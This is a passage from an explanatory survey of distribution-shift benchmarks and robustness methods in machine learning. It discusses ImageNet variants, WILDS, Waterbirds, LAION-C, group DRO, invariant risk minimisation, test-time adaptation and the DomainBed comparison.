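Another suspect was overuse of the old test. Researchers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same photographs, which could have favoured models that happened to suit them. In that case the newest models, which came after the most tuning, should have lost the most. But across the models, the new accuracy was approximately

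new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each additional point on the old test therefore came with slightly more than one additional point on the new test. This rules out the most worrying kind of overuse of the old test, but not a kind that lowers every model's score on the new test by the same amount.

The remaining possible cause was the choice of photographs. Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when they took only the pictures with the highest selection frequencies, and 3.2 points lower when they required a selection frequency of at least 70%. All the pictures came from Flickr and had correct labels, yet across the three new sets, a detail of how the researchers chose among them could change accuracy by about 14 points.

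Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. A confusing photograph can get a high selection frequency because the ten workers who judged it happened to recognise it. Flickr's unfiltered results contain many more confusing photographs than ImageNet does, so more of them get through this way. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping coins from two piles, one of fair coins and one of trick coins that always land heads. A fair coin that lands heads on all ten flips has the same record as a trick coin, but it is still fair.

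In a simple model of this process, the new test set is a mixture of photographs like ImageNet's and photographs like the unfiltered pool. With n workers per photograph, the share that resembles the unfiltered pool is

(α + β) / (n + α + β)

where α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in the pool. If both are 2, which is only an illustration, ten workers leave a share of 4/14, or 29%, and forty workers reduce it to 9%.

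Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original test set and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, although earlier measurements had put ImageNetV2 slightly higher. After correcting for the difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

The drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that models fail on photographs just like the ones they were tested on. But people who use a classifier may well give it harder photographs than ImageNet's, and the whole drop would matter to them.

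### New styles, viewpoints and hard photographs

Other benchmarks make a larger change on purpose. ImageNet's collectors had asked for photographs only, not paintings or drawings. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) instead collected renditions of objects for ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions), such as cartoons, embroidery, origami, sculptures, tattoos and toys. They searched mainly on Flickr, and graduate students checked the pictures that paid workers had approved. The dataset contains 30,000 images from 200 of ImageNet's classes. ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs from these classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

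For *ObjectNet*, Barbu and colleagues randomized backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints so that a model couldn't rely on, say, chairs being upright and in a dining room. According to Neurohive's trade-press article *ObjectNet*, workers followed instructions to produce 50,000 images in 313 classes. Researchers use the 113 classes that are also in ImageNet to compare results on the two tests. Models' accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

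Some of that loss may instead come from how the test presented objects. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) criticises the test for giving models whole pictures when they had learned from pictures of individual objects. Finding an object in a scene is a different task from naming it, so the paper proposes cutting out each object before testing the model. However, Neurohive describes the objects as mostly centred and unobstructed, so finding them should not have been especially hard.

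ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that models get wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected photographs from sites such as Flickr and the nature site iNaturalist, and removed every one that a pair of ResNet-50 models could classify correctly. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear, which left 1,452, and selected 80 by hand. The full set has 7,500 photographs in 200 classes.

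Models that were not used to select the photographs also performed poorly on them. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, classified about 2% of them correctly, whereas ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on the usual photographs of the same classes. The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%. Many of the errors involved familiar shortcuts, such as mistaking a hummingbird feeder for a hummingbird.

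A score of 2% doesn't measure how often a model will fail in use, because the researchers deliberately removed the photographs that were easy for ResNet-50. In the dragonfly example, they removed 89% of the photographs at the first step. But ImageNet-A does show that different networks share many weaknesses, so a developer can't count on a second model to catch the errors of the first.

### Shifts from real use

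In many applications, the shift comes from where or when people collected the data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) contains ten datasets with shifts of this kind, including photographs from different wildlife cameras and satellite images from different regions and years.

One of the ten datasets, Camelyon17, contains small microscope images of lymph node tissue from five hospitals. The model has to decide whether the centre of each image contains tumour tissue. It trains on images from three hospitals, developers use a fourth to choose between versions of the model, and the test images come from the fifth. The hospitals have different patients and stain and scan their slides differently. In the original experiments, models trained in the ordinary way were 93.2% accurate on new images from the three training hospitals and 70.3% accurate on images from the fifth. Later entries on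 the benchmark's public leaderboard passed 90% there, so the fifth hospital's images contain enough information for a model to do much better.

Images from a new hospital can differ in many ways at once. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to separate such changes with a dataset of shop fronts from Google Street View, where the model has to identify the type of business. They trained models on 200,000 images taken in North America in 2019 with a new camera system, then tested them on images from a different country, year or camera, keeping the other two fixed. Error rates roughly doubled on shop fronts in France, while the older camera and earlier years made much less difference. French shop fronts look different from North American ones, and the researchers could find no equally consistent visual differences between cameras or years.

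The benchmarks above score only whether the model is right. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) also score whether it can tell when it is likely to be wrong, reasoning that nobody can collect enough data to make a model robust in every situation. Their data come from the technology company Yandex and cover weather prediction, machine translation and the movement of vehicles around self-driving cars. They assume that developers know nothing in advance about how the data will shift, whereas WILDS supplies information such as which hospital an image came from.

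For the weather task, models trained on measurements from September 2018 to early April 2019 in tropical, dry and mild climates. The shifted test used measurements from May to July 2019 in snowy and polar climates. An ensemble of ten models classified precipitation correctly 68.2% of the time under familiar conditions and 46.7% under shifted ones. Its typical temperature error (root mean square error) rose from 1.52°C to 2.37°C.

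The season and the climate changed together, so the test can't show which contributed more to the drop in performance. The mix of weather also changed. A rule that always predicted the same common type of precipitation was right 37.9% of the time in the familiar test and 30.0% in the shifted one, so label shift may explain part of the drop.

Malinin and colleagues score a model's uncertainty estimates by imagining a human expert who takes over the model's most uncertain predictions. They plot the remaining error as the expert takes over more predictions, then measure the area under the curve, with a smaller area being better.

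If a model is wrong on 40% of cases and its uncertainty is unrelated to its errors, the error rate falls in a straight line from 40% to zero as the expert takes over more cases, and the area is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If its uncertainty identifies its errors perfectly, the expert removes them all after taking over 40% of the cases, and the area is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08. A more accurate model, wrong on 20% of cases but with useless uncertainty, has an area of 0.10. The combined score therefore ranks this model below the less accurate one with perfect uncertainty. That makes sense if an expert is available, but accuracy should matter more if the system has to work alone, which is a good reason to report accuracy separately, as Malinin and colleagues do.

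### Changed group proportions

Waterbirds is a benchmark for subpopulation shift. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are over water and 95% of the landbirds are over land. In the test images, each kind of bird is equally common on both backgrounds.

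The main score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model classifies least accurately. An ordinarily trained model averaged 97.3% with the groups weighted as in training, but only 60.0% on the worst group. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, or 1.2%, so a model could misclassify 40% of such birds and lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy.

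In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry (2020) combined ImageNet's classes into broader ones, such as "dog", and used different members of each broad class for training and testing. A model might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. Accuracy typically fell by more than 30 percentage points. Importance weighting, which can help with Waterbirds, cannot help here because the training data has no examples from the test groups.

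### Time and tables

Wild-Time, a benchmark that Yao, Choi and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains models on earlier data and tests them on later data. Its five datasets include yearbook portraits, satellite images, hospital records and news headlines. On average, models performed about 20% worse on the later data. This setup resembles ordinary practice, since developers always train on past data. However, it tests models without updating them, and many companies retrain theirs regularly.

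Many important systems use tables instead of images, with one row for each patient, borrower or household. TableShift (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023) includes 15 prediction tasks in areas such as health, finance and education, with shifts between places or groups of people. Accuracy fell more on tasks where the frequency of the labels had changed more.

WhyShift also helps identify which part of the distribution is responsible for a drop in performance. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared a model's errors on the kinds of input that occur in both the original and new populations. If the model does worse on these inputs in the new population, unfamiliar inputs can't be the reason, so the relation between input and answer must have changed. For example, a model that predicts income from education and occupation may fail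 when it moves from California to Puerto Rico because people with the same education and job earn less there. The researchers attributed about four-fifths of the large drops they studied mainly to such changes.

These drops are mostly concept shift, whereas the ImageNet benchmarks keep P(y | x) fixed as far as possible, since a blurred picture of a dog should still be labeled "dog". Liu and colleagues' survey of distribution shift and AI safety therefore treats corruption, changes of style and repeated data collection as changes in P(x) alone. A model could do well on all of these image tests and still perform poorly under the concept shift that caused most of the drops in WhyShift. Tables may show more concept shift than images partly because they leave out relevant information. If the rows recorded local wages or the cost of living, some of the apparent concept shift between California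 and Puerto Rico might turn out to be a change in the inputs.

The table lists the benchmarks with their early results.

| Benchmark | What changes | What stays the same | Early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Image quality | Photographs and labels | ResNet-50: mCE 76.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | The individual photographs | Classes, source and procedure | Best model: accuracy 82.9% → 72.2% |
| ImageNet-R | Style | Classes | ResNet-50: accuracy 92.1% → 36.1% |
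| ObjectNet | Background, rotation and viewpoint | The 113 shared classes | Accuracy down 40 to 45 points |
| ImageNet-A | Only photographs that fool ResNet-50 | Classes | DenseNet-121: accuracy about 2% |
| Camelyon17 (WILDS) | Hospital | Task | Accuracy 93.2% → 70.3% |
| Shifts (weather) | Season and climate | Task and types of measurement | Accuracy 68.2% → 46.7% |
| Waterbirds | Proportions of the groups | The four groups | 97.3% on average, 60.0% in the worst group |
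| BREEDS | Members of each broad class | Broad classes | Accuracy typically down more than 30 points |
| Wild-Time | Date | Task | Performance down about 20% on average |
| TableShift | Place or population | Task | Larger drops where labels changed more |
| WhyShift | Mostly place | Task | Most large drops due mainly to concept shift |

The sizes of these drops can't be used to rank the shifts by danger. A task with 1,000 classes leaves more room for error than one with two, and ImageNet-A's photographs were chosen for their difficulty.

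### Do artificial shifts predict natural ones?

Artificial damage to images, such as simulated fog, is easy to produce and control, but deployed classifiers have to handle real conditions. By the time Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R, other researchers had argued that success on artificial tests did not carry over to natural shifts.

Researchers tested whether robustness to simulated blur carries over to real blur by collecting 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Models that handled ImageNet-C's simulated blur better also tended to handle real blur better. The researchers also trained ResNet-50 on artificially distorted images and tested it on ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of objects made by people. The best combination of methods reduced its error rate from 63.9% to 53.2%, so the benefit extended beyond artificially distorted images.

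But similar methods hardly helped with the French shop fronts, probably because training on distorted images makes a model rely less on texture and fine detail, which is useful for drawings and blurry photographs but doesn't teach it what a French pharmacy looks like. The comparison is limited, because Google kept each version of the Street View data for only 30 days and the researchers could test only some of their methods on it. On this evidence, artificial tests are informative about natural shifts that affect an image in a similar way, and a developer who expects a different kind of shift needs a test for that shift.

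### Choosing a model with the test data

A benchmark is meant to contain conditions the developers have not prepared for. If they try many models and report the one that scores best on the shifted test, they have used information they would not have before deployment.

Underspecification can make the effect large. On Camelyon17, accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across repeated runs of ordinary training. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will be about 10 points above the average. A developer who used the fifth hospital's labels to pick that run could report 80% accuracy instead of 70% without improving the training method. This is why WILDS sets aside the fourth hospital for choosing a model. The DomainBed project, discussed in the next section, made the rule for choosing a model central to its comparisons.

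Hendrycks and Dietterich took a similar precaution with ImageNet-C. They discouraged training on the 15 test corruptions and supplied four others, including speckle noise and spatter on the lens, for developers to use when choosing a model. However, Li and colleagues cite research which found that some training methods did well on ImageNet-C only because they used distortions similar to those in the test. In Shifts, the development data and the final test data come from different months, and the final test adds the polar climate, so a model tuned to the first shift is tested on a different one.

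### When the unfamiliar is already in the training data

All the ImageNet variants test robustness to distribution shift only if the model learned from ImageNet or something like it. Hendrycks and colleagues recognised this problem in 2020. Training first on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images, reduced ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R only from 63.9% to 62.8%. Training on a billion Instagram images could help more, but Instagram contains drawings and tattoos like those in ImageNet-R, so the researchers did not count this as evidence that more data makes a model robust.

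Web-scale training sets have since made the problem widespread. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) reported in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, was about 89% accurate on ImageNet-R and 77% accurate on ImageNet-A. CLIP may have learned to recognise objects in unfamiliar forms, or its training images may have already included these forms.

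Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, for the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. They easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. This shows that the training data contain such images, but not how much a model's success depends on them.

Two studies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP generalizes well because its training data resemble the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), they removed the training images most similar to the test images, until the training data were no closer to the tests than ImageNet is. CLIP's overall performance stayed high. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), they trained CLIP on natural photographs alone, and it did much worse on renditions. Removing the closest matches to a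 drawing of a dog, as in the first study, still leaves plenty of other drawings in the training data. CLIP's success therefore owes a good deal to having seen drawings at all, and little to near-copies of the test images.

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to test models on unfamiliar images again, using six kinds of distortion too strange to be common even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, another redraws it in short vertical strokes, and a third covers it with small patches from other images. The rest add geometric shapes, glitches or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Each kind has five levels of severity. The model chooses between 16 broad classes, so random guessing would give an accuracy of about 6%.

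The researchers offer some evidence that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two collections of images. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also point out that models find LAION-C harder, but this is weaker evidence, since even a familiar distortion can be hard if it destroys information.

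To check that the task was possible, the researchers trained a model on other ImageNet photographs with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted photographs hardly changed. Most of the distorted images therefore contain enough information to be classified. The experiment also shows how much contamination could matter, because familiarity with the distortions alone raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

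A model from the EVA family scored 67.5%, the highest of any model that had not trained on the distortions. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, though both date from 2024 and newer systems may do better. ResNet-50, an older model, scored 19.9%. Nineteen people also classified the images in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each one. They averaged 47.0%, and the best of them scored 55.2%.

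Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform people on unfamiliar images, but the results varied by type of distortion. The best human scored slightly higher than the best model on mosaics (58.0% to 53.6%) and glitches (78.7% to 78.2%), and slightly lower on vertical strokes. The models' large average lead came from the other three distortions, including geometric shapes, where the best model scored 81.0% and the best human 40.4%. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the "best human" is not the same person across all six.

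A high score doesn't prove that a model recognises the object, either. At the highest level, the small patches cover about 92% of it, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models rely on the background that is still visible, as a classifier might identify a cow by the grass. The models also tended to make different mistakes from people.

Like the benchmarks it is meant to replace, LAION-C could end up in training data. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it, but they have published the images and code, and a company that collects training data from the whole web may pick them up unintentionally.

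## What makes a model more robust?

The most direct way to prepare a model for a shift is to train it on examples from the new conditions. This worked well on LAION-C's distortions. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) similarly notes that when a benchmark trains a model on photographs and tests it on cartoons, the easiest option in practice would be to collect a few labelled cartoons. Developers who can't get such examples, or don't know which ones they will need, have to assume something about how the deployment distribution will differ from the training distribution. Methods for improving robustness differ mainly in which assumption they are based on.

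### Importance weighting

Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, and also that the developers can estimate how much more or less common each kind of input will become. During training, they multiply the loss on each example by a weight:

w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_train(x)

An input that will be twice as common in use counts double. The weighted average loss over the training distribution then equals the risk in deployment, because the training probability cancels:

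p_train(x) × w(x) × loss = p_deploy(x) × loss

In the earlier road-scene example, daytime images make up 90% of the training set but 40% of the images in the delivery vans. Each daytime training image therefore gets a weight of 0.40/0.90 ≈ 0.44, and each night image gets 0.60/0.10 = 6. Out of 1,000 training images, the 900 taken by day have a total weight of 400 and the 100 taken at night have a total weight of 600, which matches the mix in the vans.

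But 100 images now determine three-fifths of the result, so a few unusual ones can change it a lot. Statisticians measure this cost by the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (900 × 0.44² + 100 × 6²), or about 265, so the 1,000 weighted images are worth roughly as much as 265 images from the vans. If only 1% of the training images showed night scenes, the 1,000 images would be worth about 28. If none did, calculating the weight for night images would require dividing by zero.

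For photographs, nobody can write down p_train(x) or p_deploy(x). If the developers have unlabelled images from the vans, they can train a second classifier to distinguish them from an equal number of training images. If this classifier gives probability c that an image came from the vans, the image's weight is c / (1 − c). For a night image, c should be 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 6/7, which again gives a weight of 6.

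Without deployment data, developers have to guess the weights. Liu and colleagues describe a method called Just Train Twice, which first trains a simple model and then gives extra weight to the examples that model misclassified. These are meant to be the examples on which a shortcut fails, such as photos of cows on beaches. But a simple model also misclassifies examples with the wrong label, so the method can magnify the effect of labelling mistakes.

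Weighting often affects a large neural network less than the formula suggests. Such a network can fit every training example almost perfectly, so its loss on each one is close to zero, and multiplying that loss by 6 changes very little. Sagawa and colleagues, who created the Waterbirds benchmark, cite research that found weighting had little effect unless developers also used regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit the data.

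### Distributionally robust optimisation

Importance weighting prepares a model for one particular deployment distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prepares it for a whole set of them by minimising the highest risk in the set:

minimise over θ: the maximum of E_Q[loss(f(x), y)] over all distributions Q in the set

DRO assumes that the set contains the deployment distribution. A very broad set makes this more likely, but its worst member may be so implausible that preparing for it makes the model needlessly pessimistic. Sagawa and colleagues therefore use a narrower set, which contains every mixture of groups that the developers have identified in the training data. The risk on a mixture is a weighted average of the risks on its groups, so it can't be higher than the risk on the worst group. The objective becomes

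minimise over θ: the maximum of R_g(θ) over all groups g

Suppose the developers of the road-scene classifier can choose between the existing model, with 95% accuracy by day and 70% at night, and another with 88% by day and 82% at night. Group DRO would select the second because its accuracy on its worst group, night, is higher. In the delivery vans, the second model's accuracy would be 84.4% instead of 80%. In the school buses, where 99% of the driving is by day, it would be 87.9% instead of 94.75%. The second model would be at least 82% accurate on any mix of day and night, but about 7 points less accurate than the existing one if the system is used almost entirely by day.

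The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It repeatedly raises the weights of groups with high loss and updates the model using the new weights. Developers have to know which group each training example belongs to, but the model doesn't need this information to make predictions.

At first, group DRO did little for large networks, because they classified every training image correctly and so no group had a high training loss to reduce. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men are rare. Worst-group accuracy on it was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO.

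Group DRO worked much better once Sagawa and colleagues added strong regularisation, either by stopping training early or by penalising large parameters. With the penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, while ordinary training fell to 21.3%. A strongly regularised network can't fit every training example, and ordinary training fitted the rare group poorly. Memorisation also hurts accuracy more on small groups, so the researchers added a margin of C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant that developers tune. A group of 56 images gets ten times the margin of a group of 5,600. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 90.5%.

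The worst-group accuracies below are from a wider search over settings. MultiNLI is a language task that includes identifying whether two sentences contradict each other, and words such as "never" are a misleading clue.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Extra weight for rare groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

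Simple weighting produced most of the gain on the two image tasks but failed on MultiNLI, apparently because training emphasised the rare group too much and the others too little. Group DRO reduced average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0% to 93.5%, which is a small loss if the rare group matters. But the researchers built the dataset around a known correlation and labelled the groups accordingly, and a developer who has not noticed the correlation has no reason to define those groups.

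### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant for shifts that go beyond new mixtures of the training conditions. It assumes that the training data come from several known domains, such as countries or hospitals, and that some features predict the answer in the same way in all of them and will do so in new domains too. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) gives the example of cows, which usually stand on grass in pictures from Ireland but more often on city streets in pictures from India. The shape of a cow is the same in both countries.

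Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, who proposed the method, explain it with three variables. The input x_1 is random with variance σ². The answer y is x_1 plus noise of the same variance, and a second input, x_2, is y plus noise with variance 1. The best linear prediction of y is

x_1 × 1/(σ² + 1) + x_2 × σ²/(σ² + 1)

If σ² is 10 in one domain and 20 in another, the best coefficient for x_2 is 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second. If a model uses only x_1, its best coefficient is 1 in both. Ordinary training gives x_2 a large coefficient because using it reduces the error, and DRO over the two domains does too, since x_2 is useful in every mixture of them. But x_2 is an effect of y, so predictions that rely on it can become arbitrarily bad if something else starts to influence x_2.

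IRM divides a model into a part Φ that extracts features and a final classifier w that turns them into a prediction:

minimise over Φ and w: the sum of R_e(w(Φ(x))) over the training domains e

subject to: w has the lowest possible risk, given Φ, in every training domain

This would rule out x_2, because the best coefficients differ between the domains when the model uses it. The constraint is difficult to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

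minimise over f: the sum of [R_e(f) + λ × (slope_e)²] over the training domains e

Here slope_e is the rate at which the risk in domain e changes when one scales all the model's outputs up slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the slope is zero in every domain, a slight rescaling would not lower the risk in any of them.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested a version of its method, IRM, on coloured handwritten digits. The model had to say whether a digit was below 5, but the researchers reversed 25% of the labels, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test, while IRM gave 70.8% and 66.9%.

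Kamath and colleagues later found that the penalty can fail even on a simplified version of this task, in which each image is reduced to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Shape disagreed with the label 10% of the time, while colour disagreed 20% of the time in one training domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the test. The test loss was 0.18 with the original constraint, 0.28 with ordinary training and 0.38 with the practical version of IRM. All three models gave the same yes-or-no answers and so were equally accurate, but the practical version had the highest loss because its confidence depended heavily on colour. It imposes only the weaker condition that rescaling the model's outputs would not help, and a model that uses colour can meet that condition.

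*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes a linear model in which IRM finds the right features if there are more training domains than features that vary between them. Otherwise, IRM still relies on some of the varying features. If X-rays differed between hospitals in 100 such ways, IRM would need data from at least 101 hospitals.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that almost minimises IRM's penalised objective and behaves almost ideally in the training domains, but behaves like an ordinarily trained model in domains that differ enough from those. If the correlations from training reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. Developers therefore can't take a low value of the objective as evidence that the model has learned the right features, although the result doesn't prove that training would find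 such a predictor.

### Matching features across domains

Other methods try to give the features the same distribution in every domain. CORAL matches the features' means and covariances across domains. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains a second network to identify the domain from the features, and trains the network that produces the features to make this identification fail. These methods reduce the divergence between domains in the Ben-David bound, but they can also increase λ, the error of the best single model for both domains.

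In the pneumonia data, for example, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai were positive, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. If the features had exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, a classifier using them would flag the same share of patients at each. Its error rates at the two hospitals would then add up to at least 33 percentage points, however well it was trained. Matching features separately for each label avoids this problem, but it assumes that patients with the same diagnosis have the same distribution of features at both hospitals.

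### Data augmentation

Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of its examples, such as cropped or mirrored photographs. It assumes that the developers know which changes leave the right answer the same. If T is a collection of such changes, training minimises

the average of loss(f(t(x)), y) over the training examples and over random changes t from T

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think of augmentation as feature removal, because a model can't rely on a feature that keeps changing at random. Turning the coloured digits grey removes colour. In the test by Arjovsky and colleagues, a model given only grey digits reached 73.0% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for IRM. The comparison is not quite fair to IRM, because the grey model's developers already knew that colour was unreliable, while IRM had to learn this from the training data.

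The same change could ruin a classifier for traffic lights. A picture of a cow rotated by 180 degrees still shows a cow, but a rotated 6 becomes a 9. Developers therefore have to know the task well enough to choose changes that don't alter the correct label. The tests on renditions and French shop fronts also suggested that augmentation helps mainly with changes that resemble those used in training.

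A method called mixup blends pairs of training examples and their labels. An image that is 70% a dog photo and 30% a guitar drawing gets the label "70% dog, 30% guitar". Blending examples from different domains trains the model on inputs between those domains, on the assumption that its predictions should change gradually from one to the other.

### Adaptation at test time

Test-time adaptation changes a model after deployment, using the unlabelled inputs it receives. It doesn't require developers to predict the shift, but it assumes that the inputs reveal how the model should change.

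One simple form uses the normalisation layers that many image networks contain. Such a layer rescales an internal feature a to

(a − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the feature's average and standard deviation on the training data. Suppose a feature averages 5 on clear photographs, with a standard deviation of 2, and fog raises its average to 8. An ordinary foggy photograph then gets a value of 1.5, although the same scene in clear weather would get 0. Recalculating μ from recent foggy photographs brings the value back to 0. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions by Covariate Shift Adaptation*, found that replacing the training statistics in this way reduced ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 62.2%.

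Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2021), in *Tent*, also adjust some of the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident. They minimise the entropy of the predicted probabilities:

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K)

Entropy is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when it gives every class the same probability. Minimising it helps if the model's top prediction is usually right. If the model assigns a 60% probability to a pedestrian at night being a post, minimising entropy can increase its confidence in the wrong answer.

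The recent inputs may also be unrepresentative. The camera on a delivery van parked in a depot might record only other vans for an hour. The new averages would then reflect the subject of the pictures as well as the lighting, and normalisation would remove information that the classifier needs. Adaptation to unlabelled inputs also cannot correct a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as a change in the definition of "dog" to include cats. Safety testing becomes harder too, because the model keeps changing after the developers have tested it. They would also have to test the adaptation procedure, on sequences of inputs like those it will receive in use.

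### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of methods for domain generalisation, the problem of learning from several domains and performing well in a new one. Published results were hard to compare because the experiments used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare nine methods, including ordinary training, under the same conditions.

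DomainBed contains seven collections of images, each divided into domains. In one of them, PACS, the domains are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The researchers trained networks on all but one domain and tested them on the one left out, then repeated this for each domain. For every method and left-out domain, they tried 20 random combinations of settings. They ran the study three times, which required training 45,900 networks.

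They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 combinations. The first is to test each model on new examples from the training domains. The second is to leave out each training domain in turn and test a model on it. The third uses labelled examples from the hidden domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and don't consider it a valid way to compare methods, because a developer wouldn't have those examples. The table gives average accuracy over the seven collections for some of the methods. MMD is another method that matches features across domains.

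| Method | Settings chosen on training domains | Settings chosen by leaving out a domain | Settings chosen on the hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |

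No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. Their version of ordinary training also beat the best published results for specialised methods on the four datasets where they compared them. On PACS, for example, it reached 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best published result. The researchers suspect this was due to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. The specialised methods might also have improved with the same treatment in the original studies, but much of their reported advantage may have come from comparison with weak versions of ordinary training.

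The coloured digits show why the choice of settings matters. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on the training domains, IRM and ordinary training both averaged about 52% across the three digit domains. When they used the hidden domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. Ignoring colour lowers accuracy in domains where colour predicts the label well, so a developer who chooses settings by accuracy in those domains will tend to reject models that ignore it. IRM could find the right features, but only with data from the hidden domain, which a developer would not have.

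Group DRO's poor result on DomainBed is consistent with its success on Waterbirds. The method assumes that the test distribution is a mixture of known groups from training. This holds in Waterbirds, where all four combinations of bird and background appear in training, but not in DomainBed, where the test domain is absent from training.

However, an average over seven collections can hide differences between them. DANN was 1.3 points better than ordinary training on VLCS, a collection of photographs from four older datasets, and 2.8 points worse on DomainNet. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that every method depends on an assumption about the hidden domain that nobody can test in advance, so whether a method helps depends on the problem. They do not rule out that some method could beat ordinary training.

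### Later comparisons

The original WILDS experiments gave much the same result with shifts from real use. CORAL, IRM and group DRO did not consistently improve on ordinary training. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests a reason. Many of these methods add a penalty to the training loss, and a model may reduce the penalty by becoming less accurate on the training domains, which also makes it less accurate elsewhere. The paper's alternative reduces the penalty as far as possible without raising the training loss.

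Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested the idea that a model should use only causes of the answer. For each of 16 prediction tasks using tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, they picked out the features that causally influence the answer, trained one model on those and another on all the features, and tested both in a new domain. They report that the model with all the features was more accurate on every task, in both the familiar and the new domain. Its accuracy fell no further than the other model's when the domain changed. Recent methods based on causal theory did no better than ordinary training on the causal features.

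Causal theory predicts stability only if the relation between the causes and the answer stays the same. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), a reply to the study, found that this relation had changed for several of the causal features, while some non-causal features remained reliable. It argues that the experiments therefore violated the theory's assumptions rather than disproving its prediction. This defends the theory but doesn't help developers much, since the assumptions failed on ordinary data about jobs and health. Tables also leave out many causes. If a table about income doesn't record people's skills, a non-causal feature such as the kind of car they own may carry some of the missing information, and may still do so in another state.

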